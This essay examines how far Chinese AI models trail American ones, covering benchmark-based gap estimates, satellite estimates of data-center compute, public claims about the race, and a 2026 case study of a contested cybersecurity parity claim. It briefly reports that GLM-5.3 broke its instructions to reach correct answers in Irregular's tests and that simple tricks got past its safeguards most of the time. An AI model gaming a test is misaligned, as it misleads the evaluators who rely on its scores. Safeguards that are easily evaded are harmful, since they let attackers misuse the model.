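DeepSeek released the model, called R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known one, o1, the previous September. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1.

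A figure of $5.576 million alarmed investors, many of whom took it to be the cost of catching up with OpenAI. It came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which the company made R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with American export limits, by a rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that the total excluded its earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. The figure was a fair estimate of the cost of renting the machines for one training run, but a poor guide to the cost of building a company that could do the same.

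On 27 January Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, almost $600 billion, the most any company had ever lost in a day. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and on 29 January Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. Andreessen's comparison also fits, perhaps unintentionally, because people inferred too much from both events. Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but Americans inferred hundreds of missiles that didn't exist. When a Chinese laboratory came close to the best public model with R1, investors inferred that AI would need far fewer chips. American companies bought more chips, and Nvidia's shares were at a record high again by late June.

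The claim that DeepSeek had caught up was closer to the truth. By the method in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. V3 had been much further behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses a different index, matches it with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that was 9.8 months older. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei similarly wrote that V3 was close to American models "7-10 months older". He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter chip controls, but the tracker's later measurement supports his estimate.

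DeepSeek therefore seemed to make up more than five months in four weeks, though its general pace must have been much slower. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek quickly found a way to train one. Soviet physicists were in a similar position after Hiroshima, when they knew that a bomb was possible.

At the end of September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them and solved over 20 percent more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One smaller American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average.

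CAISI's results show that by autumn DeepSeek was behind the best American models and not unusually cheap. They don't show whether R1 matched o1 in January, because the American models in the comparison, such as GPT-5, came out months after R1.

### How a score becomes a gap in months

Testers usually combine scores from several benchmarks into an index. To measure how far behind an open-weight model is, they find the first closed model that matched its score. A closed model is one that people can use only through its maker's service.

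gap = date of measurement − date when a public closed model first scored s or more

In October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a score of 160 on a cybersecurity index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The closed models on either side of it were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, with 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, with 162 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Closed models therefore passed 160 between those two releases, six to seven months before mid-October.

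A small error in a score can change the estimated gap by weeks. On its general index, Epoch AI equated an average gap of 8 points with four months, or about two weeks per point. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the cybersecurity index are based on only a few tests.

Raschka applied the same method to general ability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index designed to compare models over several years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led the United States by about three months among models that anyone can download.

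### Why the answer depends on the date

When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, Raschka's method gave a gap of 64 days. The gap grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because nobody released a better open-weight model, and it will keep growing until somebody does, then drop suddenly. Estimates will therefore look alarming to Americans just after a Chinese release and reassuring just before the next one, even if neither country has changed its pace.

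The estimated gap also depends on which date is used for the Chinese model. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, before anyone could download it, and counting to that date gives about 52 days. Using an earlier date also shortens the gap for GLM-5.3. CAISI had tested that model by 17 September, so counting from April to its release, instead of to October, gives at most five and a half months.

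A gap measured in points is even less stable. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that on its first day Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and ahead of Fable 5.1. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. The gap widened because American companies had released better models in November.

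### Why the answer depends on the test

Since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how well AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

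| Open-weight model | Gap on the Intelligence Index | Gap on AISI's short tasks | Gap on AISI's simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

(The first column of gaps comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*.)

Long tasks probably widen the gap because mistakes compound. If a model has a 98 percent chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it finishes all 32 steps about half the time. At 95 percent, it finishes less than a fifth of the time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests.

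In December 2026 AISI repeated the exercise on three new networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) rates Kimi about equal to an Anthropic model from June. By that comparison, Kimi was four months behind when Moonshot first sold it and five months behind when the weights came out. By Raschka's general measure, it was two months behind.

The estimated gap also depends on whether developers can see the benchmark questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models are four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The most likely reason is that developers train on public questions or very similar material, deliberately or not. Makers of closed models can do this too, so the difference suggests only that makers of open models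 gain more from it. The gap on these benchmarks was smallest around the release of R1, but on the Intelligence Index it was smallest with DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than a year later.

Even a private test can mislead if testers don't watch how the model gets its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have scored it too high.

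AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models because it didn't tune the tests to get the best out of them. It also gave every model the same token allowance, regardless of price. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus 4.5. If attempts fail partly by chance, a test that allowed equal spending on each model would show a smaller gap.

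Estimates of the average gap have stayed within a fairly narrow range. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla. The largest recent gaps are in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

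Models are hard to compare over several years because a test that is hard for one generation is easy for the next, and no index fully solves this problem. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, divides the period since 2022 into eras, each with its own benchmarks. "Three months behind" may therefore refer to quite different abilities in 2026 than in 2024.

### What the tests miss

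All of these estimates compare published models, but laboratories also have better ones that they haven't released. The gap between the laboratories is the published gap, plus the time American companies hold back a finished model, minus the time Chinese companies do. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, a published gap of three months means a real gap of five. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the scores earlier, but nobody outside the companies knows how much earlier.

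Estimates based on open-weight models also leave out closed Chinese services such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users. If the best closed Chinese model is better than Kimi, China is less far behind than those estimates suggest.

A developer can also deliberately make a model worse at something. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot reduced Kimi's ability to write working attacks on software before publishing the weights. A cybersecurity score for that model therefore measures only the published version, and Moonshot could presumably build a more dangerous one. This makes the match with Anthropic's June model somewhat more impressive.

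Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, is the hardest omission to correct for in these estimates. In April 2025 a House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably done this with American models. DeepSeek's researchers said in *Nature* that September that they hadn't copied OpenAI's reasoning, though the web pages in their training data contained text that OpenAI's models had written. The committee relied partly on evidence from OpenAI, which, like DeepSeek, had a stake in the answer.

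An attacker can use a distilled model's abilities as well as any others, but distillation matters for forecasts. A company that learns from a rival's outputs may stay three months behind for years without being able to overtake, because it would have nobody to learn from if it got ahead. The gap would also widen if the rival stopped the copying.

The view that Chinese AI progress is all copying had something like a test in the autumn of 2026. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), 佘 (2026) describes how American companies and agencies acted against distillation while Chinese laboratories released little of note, and readers began to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the column presents as a direct counterexample to that view. It is a weak counterexample, because Moonshot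 made the model by training an existing one further and may have collected any copied material before the crackdown. Moonshot says its progress came from new designs. Another year of strong Chinese models under the tighter defenses would be much better evidence.

### Measuring a data center from above

Many Americans argue that compute, more than any particular model, will determine who stays ahead. China doesn't publish how much compute it has, so researchers estimate it from outside.

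Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a cabinet of modern AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary one, so an AI data center needs rows of large fans and cooling towers that a satellite can photograph. Vannevar Bush could not tell what a German power station's electricity was for. Heavy cooling around a windowless building, with backup generators and a substation beside it, is a much more specific sign of how the electricity is being used.

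According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the analysts first identify the type of cooling unit and estimate its capacity from the number and size of its fans. Then they calculate the power that the computers can use:

computing power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. They have also made bad mistakes, once estimating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another. They now expect to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five.

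Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, apply the method to a site in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. The site has three zones of nearly identical buildings. They left out one zone because it has few cooling towers. The other two have four finished buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing.

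The analysts looked for water vapor above the towers, cars parked in front, and the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite pictures, and judged that three buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a report that about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty.

Satellite images don't show which chips the Horinger data center contains, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with whatever it was selling about four months earlier. That gave 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty range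 for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Why the compute gap has no single size

Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Cottier and Bye think two others match or slightly exceed it. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James 2026) relayed a report that Z.ai had finished another site, a one-gigawatt data center filled with Chinese chips, and had switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40 percent of Colossus 2. Either most of the site was still without power or chips, or the report was exaggerated, or Epoch AI has missed the biggest data center in China. The first seems the most likely, and new satellite images could check it.

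Comparing whole countries gives other answers.

| What is compared | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centers, AI or not | About 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | About 7 to 1 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute in the chips that Nvidia and Huawei make in a year | About 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |

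The first ratio comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi sell data on the subject. The second ratio is from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the last is from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The ratio rises down the table mainly because Chinese companies have plenty of electricity and buildings, use many Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, and spread their chips over more sites.

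Counting chips inside China also leaves out the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a reasonable idea of what China makes and buys, but that cloud providers don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know either unless it makes providers identify their customers. The table counts this rented compute as American, so it understates how much compute China has available and overstates how much the US has.

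Smuggled chips cause a different error. Cottier and Bye infer the type of chip from Huawei's sales, which is reasonable for Huawei's own building. If another Chinese site held smuggled Nvidia B200s, the same power would support roughly three times as much compute, and its rooftop fans would look the same. Epoch AI says that it often doesn't know who uses a site, and estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute.

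A chip's usefulness depends on its software as well as its rated speed. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. But they don't always need Western chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, fewer than half the number that Cottier and Bye count at Horinger.

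The compute gap is much larger than the gap between models. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months worldwide, and at that rate a sevenfold difference takes about two years to close, while the models are only three to seven months apart. The models are closer partly because reproducing a result takes less compute than finding it first. Rented chips and distillation probably also help. The compute gap may have more effect on things the benchmarks don't measure, such as how many experiments a laboratory can run at once or how many customers it can serve.

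### What leaders have said

Company leaders and officials rarely give a number when they talk about who is ahead. The table sets some of their statements beside the nearest measurement. The mid-2025 measurement comes from the security firm Recorded Future (2025), which combined benchmarks with expert opinion.

| Date | Statement | Nearest measurement | The speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI: DeepSeek is roughly level with the best American models | R1 130 days behind (Raschka) | His company sold training data to American laboratories |
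| May 2025 | Sam Altman, to the Senate: the American lead is "not a huge amount of time" | 3 to 6 months (Recorded Future) | OpenAI wanted light regulation and more data centers |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser: China is perhaps three to six months behind | 3 to 6 months (Recorded Future) | He wanted American chips to sell widely abroad |
| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | 3 months on average (Epoch AI, October) | His department promotes American products |
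| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia: "China is going to win the AI race" | 3 months on average (Epoch AI, October) | Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: China is "a matter of months" behind | 4 months on average (Epoch AI) | His company competes with Chinese laboratories |
| September 2026 | Mike Johnson, House speaker: a moratorium would cost the country its edge | 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, October) | He was arguing against a moratorium |

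Lutnick and Huang spoke within six weeks of each other, when the measured gap was about the same. Lutnick was introducing CAISI's evaluation, which found DeepSeek behind on almost every test, but the phrase "far behind" was his own. Huang made his forecast while complaining about American regulation and pointing to cheap electricity in China. Within hours Nvidia put out a milder statement, in which he said that China was "nanoseconds behind". The two statements are compatible because the second, exaggeration aside, described the present. Neither the benchmarks nor the chip counts supported the forecast.

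Sacks and Altman were closest to the evidence, but an estimated gap of a few months served both men's interests. A gap that small made regulation sound dangerous, and it let Sacks argue that withholding American chips would not keep China far behind.

Commentators with no product to sell could also overstate how far the gap had closed. Uren (2026) wrote in a cybersecurity newsletter on 26 June that open-weight models had "closed the gap" with the frontier and that arguments over restricting Anthropic's Mythos model no longer mattered. A few weeks later AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and its tests showed no open model near Mythos. Uren was right to warn defenders to hurry, but the gap was still narrowing when he wrote that it had closed.

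By late September the claim was closer to true. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models with abilities like Mythos's had "now arrived". They also reported that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favors chip controls, so a frightening Chinese model helps its case for them. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was 5 points behind the April version of Mythos, close enough for a fair comparison, though the best American models were by then 6 points ahead of Mythos.

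The strongest claims that China is hopelessly behind concern chips. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia, and claimed that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's ratio of 25 to 1 between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. At that ratio, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to four times Nvidia's present output. Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold by 2027 for the claim to hold, unless the Council was counting only what Huawei can make with Chinese memory chips.

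The Council's broader point, that China is far behind in the chips it makes, is well supported. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China can supply. But the Council made this point in an article arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It warned that such sales would help Chinese laboratories close the gap in models and make China a serious threat. The two positions are consistent, though quoting only one could make the Council sound complacent or alarmed.

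Alarming claims also spread more easily than measurements. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter on open models, observes that the story that China "will assuredly catch us in AI" gets more readers because it is simple. Similarly, in the Chinese press, the column about Kimi went in October from fears that Chinese models were finished to declaring "China is back" after a single release, when the measured gap was about two months and growing by a day each day.

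## Applying the wartime lessons to a claim about rival AI

On 26 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". The Chinese model was GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had released ten days earlier. Anthropic's was Claude Mythos, which the company had limited to vetted partners since April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *WSJ article claiming China has matched Anthropic*, quotes the article's main passages. The claim is good practice for applying the wartime lessons because most of the steps between the first experiment and the headline are public.

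Six checks would have caught most of the wartime mistakes:

1. Name the kind of claim: what the rival has now, its lead, its pace or its intention. Bush's advisers had evidence of German research and inferred a German bomb program.
2. Follow the source chain to the first observer, and find out what that person saw. Compton called the story of a German reactor reliable without doing this.
3. Ask whether the estimate rests on your own side's schedule, as Urey's did.
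4. Note who gains if people believe it.
5. List the traces the claim predicts and look for them, as Peierls and Fuchs did with lecture timetables.
6. Say in advance what would refute it. Nothing could have met Groves's demand that someone explain away the Germans' early interest in fission.

### From one kind of bug to parity with Mythos

The Journal's claim was about what the rival has now. "Resetting AI Race" is a much larger claim about the lead and the pace, which a test of one model can't support.

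The chain leads back to 22 June and Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. Semgrep's engineers had asked several models to look for a single type of flaw, in which a website shows one user's records to another user who changes a number in the request. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's reports that are real flaws) with recall (the share of the real flaws that it finds):

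F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that finds 55 percent of the flaws and is right in 30 percent of its reports scores about 39 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37 percent with an older Claude model and 28 percent with newer ones.

Semgrep didn't test Mythos, which appears only in the title as a play on an internet joke about the disappointing homemade version of something one wants. Semgrep warned that the test was "one task, one dataset, one run", and its results show that a difference of a few points means little. The older Claude beat the newer ones by nine points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent outside Semgrep's own software and 61 percent inside it.

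A second software company, Graphistry, had tested GLM-5.2 on 59 security puzzles. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28, while a Claude model running in Graphistry's own tool solved 35.

On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) summarized both tests as showing that GLM-5.2 "performed on par with leading U.S. models", without mentioning that Semgrep had tested for only one type of flaw. The next day, the Journal extended the comparison to Mythos. Its first paragraph limited the claim to "some cybersecurity scenarios", but its headline omitted that limit. Asokan's *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (2026) relied only on the Journal's report.

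By 1 July, Sivesind (2026) had written in *Alert* that Semgrep's tests and the Journal's reporting had "converged on the same headline", that GLM-5.2 was roughly in the same range as Mythos. Semgrep hadn't tested Mythos, so its tests couldn't have shown this. Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* went furthest, claiming that China "has finally caught up with Mythos on cybersecurity".

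The source of the claim also changed within The Verge's *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*, from Z.ai in the headline to "some researchers" in the text. Z.ai had published no cybersecurity benchmark results for the model.

Szilard's rumor took about six weeks to become Compton's "apparently reliable information", and the 2026 claim took nine days. Nobody appears to have lied in either case. In 2026, however, any reader could check Semgrep's table. eWeek did, and concluded the same week that the tests supported a narrow claim about assisted security analysis but did not show parity with Mythos.

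### What the claim predicted

According to the LessWrong rebuttal, Mythos is special because it finds flaws at scale, without anyone pointing it to the right code, and then combines several into a working attack. Weaker models can often spot the same flaw once somebody has picked out the code. If GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos, it should have been about as good at building attacks. One might also have expected Z.ai to advertise the model's hacking scores, as it did its coding scores.

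CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) checked the first prediction. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. For the American models, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scored how powerful an attack the model could build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, and the April version of Mythos earned 57 percent.

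On 285 hard hacking puzzles, the scores were 39 and 66 percent. The gap is more than six times its standard error, so luck is a very poor explanation for it. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on both tests, which also counts against Axios's milder wording. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a Claude model from February, which is about four months older.

On 26 June, anyone could have said that a clearly lower score on building attacks would be grounds for giving up the claim. CAISI produced such a score in twelve days, whereas the Allies needed two and a half years and an army in Strasbourg to rule out a German chain reaction.

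Semgrep's narrow claim held up, and the broad one, though false at first, soon became true. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, though it trailed both at building attacks. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* found that the newest models were catching up "but aren't there yet". By late September Anthropic's own researchers wrote that open models had abilities like those of Mythos.

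Anyone who took CAISI's July result to mean that China was far from matching Mythos would therefore have been wrong within three months. AISI found about the same gap that month and warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had just made.

### Schedules and interests

The June claim passes the third check because it rested on tests of the Chinese model, not on an American timetable. The forecasts around it are less clear. In May, Amodei warned that defenders had perhaps six to twelve months before abilities like those of Mythos became widely available. In June, David Sacks put the whole American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both ranges are close to the six-to-ten-month gap that AISI measured in 2025, so both men may have assumed that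 the old gap still held. That would still be better than Urey's method, because AISI had measured the gap.

Sivesind, correcting Amodei's forecast, wrote that the abilities had become widely available "inside of six weeks". Judging by what Anthropic wrote in September, it took about four months, which is less time than Amodei forecast but much more than Sivesind claimed.

Many people stood to gain from the claim. Semgrep reported that its own product came first in its test. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it sold shares in January and $65 billion by mid-July, and it planned to raise more money in Shanghai. The Chinese security company 360 released a bug-finding tool that same week and called it comparable to Mythos. In the United States, the claim helped people who objected to restrictions on Anthropic's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable 5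 and Mythos 5, and the order looked pointless if China already had an equivalent.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it had some reason to want a low Chinese score. AISI had less of a stake in the dispute over the order, so its agreement with CAISI counts for more.

### Searching for a program nobody has seen

A second claim from that June is much harder to check. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may "have things privately that are really, really good". Stamos was describing a possibility, so there is no first observer to trace. Tests of published models can't refute the claim either. Anyone checking it can only look for traces of a secret program and lower their estimate each time a search finds nothing.

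The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured how good such searches are. Start at even odds that China has a secret program well ahead of its published models. Suppose that each search would find traces 40 percent of the time if the program exists. If there is no program, it would still turn up something that looks like a trace 5 percent of the time. An empty search then multiplies the odds by

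(1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.60 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63

Three independent empty searches multiply the odds by 0.63 three times, which gives about 0.25, or a probability of 20 percent.

Finding a trace changes the probability of a program much more than an empty search does. It multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, so one apparent trace after three empty searches would raise the probability from 20 to 67 percent. But even when there is no program, three searches will produce at least one false trace about one time in seven. It is therefore worth identifying a trace before acting on it, as Pash and Goudsmit did with the thorium that turned out to be for toothpaste.

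The 20 percent figure holds only if the searches are independent. The obvious places to look are publications by leading researchers, new data centers, and state spending. All three searches would fail together if the program sat inside a big company that already had the researchers, data centers, and state funding. Its scientists could go on publishing their older work, its computers would be in buildings that analysts had already counted as commercial, and no new budget line would appear. Oppenheimer made the same point about I. G. Farben in 1943.

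Suppose the program, if it exists, has an even chance of being so well hidden that a search finds only the usual false traces. Otherwise, each search finds it 75 percent of the time. On average, a search still finds signs of a program 40 percent of the time.

| Empty searches | Probability of a program, searches independent | Probability, with one shared way of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
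| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 29% | 35% |
| 3 | 20% | 34% |
| 10 | 1% | 33% |

As with the shortcut that Groves feared, repeating the same kind of search soon adds almost no information, and the probability can't fall below a third. A different kind of source, such as an employee, would then help more than another satellite picture.

### What a 20 percent chance justifies

Groves thought a German weapon unlikely but still prepared for one. A 20 percent chance can likewise justify cheap precautions. At 20 percent, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent. A few radiation detectors met that test, but a crash AI program might not.

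| Precaution | Cost | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rival models as they appear | A small team and rented chips | Yes, at any time |
| Better intelligence on rival laboratories | Small next to a sprint | Yes |
| Repairing software with the strongest models first | Moderate, and slow | It wouldn't need to, since the repairs are useful anyway |
| Keeping track of where Chinese models run | Moderate | Yes |
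| Cutting off access to strong American models | High, because defenders lose them too | Yes, though the damage lasts |
| Releasing a strong American open-weight model | High | No, because nobody can recall the weights |
| A sprint | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Only with difficulty |

Government institutes already test rival models routinely. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a Moonshot model while its weights were still unpublished. On AISI's simulated company network, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Such results give defenders a rough idea of what to expect. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four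 months ago* reports AISI's view that the gap gives people with the strongest closed models time to prepare.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which takes the Chinese threat very seriously, recommended steps of this kind in November. It wanted the government to find out which Chinese models Americans are running and share information about threats, and it also called for building American open models. To argue for moving early, it pointed to the Chinese telecommunications equipment that small American carriers had bought because it was cheap, and that later took years and billions of dollars to remove. Keeping a list of where the models run would cost little by comparison, and nobody would regret it much if the danger turned out to be small.

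The June order against Anthropic shows that a hasty precaution can do harm that reversing it does not undo. Anthropic complied within hours, and organizations that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software could not do so for two weeks. On 26 June the government allowed roughly 100 of them to use it again, but the public version, Fable 5, was still offline at the start of July.

Better intelligence should come before the expensive measures because it could settle whether they are needed. Suppose a new source would reveal an existing program nine times in ten, with the same 5 percent rate of false traces. Starting from 20 percent, finding nothing through that source would lower the probability of a program to under 3 percent, and a report of one would raise it to 82 percent. Either result would change what a sensible government did next, whereas another weak search that found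 nothing would lower the probability only to about 14 percent.

Sprints are hard to stop for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In a comment on *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield noted that the Soviet biological weapons program had created a large group of officials and officers who had a stake in its growth and helped shape their leaders' beliefs about the need for it. A country that sprints on a 20 percent chance should expect to create such a group and then find it harder to revise its estimate.

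### Where AI differs from the bomb

Companies sell AI models and outsiders test them, so estimates of a rival's current models are far more reliable than estimates of the German bomb program were in 1942. The market also makes a large secret Chinese lead less likely, because a company that hid a model better than Mythos would give up a great deal of money and fame. Z.ai's share price is a fair guide to how much money.

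That evidence could disappear. Z.ai kept back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave only selected security partners early access. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped disclosing their work, their silence would clearly mean something, as the silence Flyorov noticed in 1942 did. But Flyorov had only one likely explanation, whereas Chinese companies might hold back strong models because they fear misuse, as American companies do.

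Unlike AI development, a bomb program also has an obvious finish line. Shen reports in *Musk, Zhipu's Tang clash over GLM-5.2 rise* that in June Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, predicted a Chinese model would match Fable 5 before the end of 2026, while Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027. Tang was right, at least by one general index, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of the later Fable 5.1 in the autumn. But by then Anthropic had a better model on the way, so China was still behind.

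The two countries may not want the same thing. Beijing's plans put wide use of AI ahead of AGI, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that constraints on the industry also push Chinese developers toward other goals. This makes it less likely that China is sprinting toward AGI and more likely that it is ahead in something that tests of the best models don't measure, such as how many factories use AI. A discovery like the one at Strasbourg is also unlikely to end the argument, because there is no single thing, like the bomb, whose absence would settle it.

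Ideas and model weights spread much faster than uranium did, through published research, open models and distillation. Graphistry raised the possibility that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't comment. The House committee thinks much of China's apparent progress rests on such copying.

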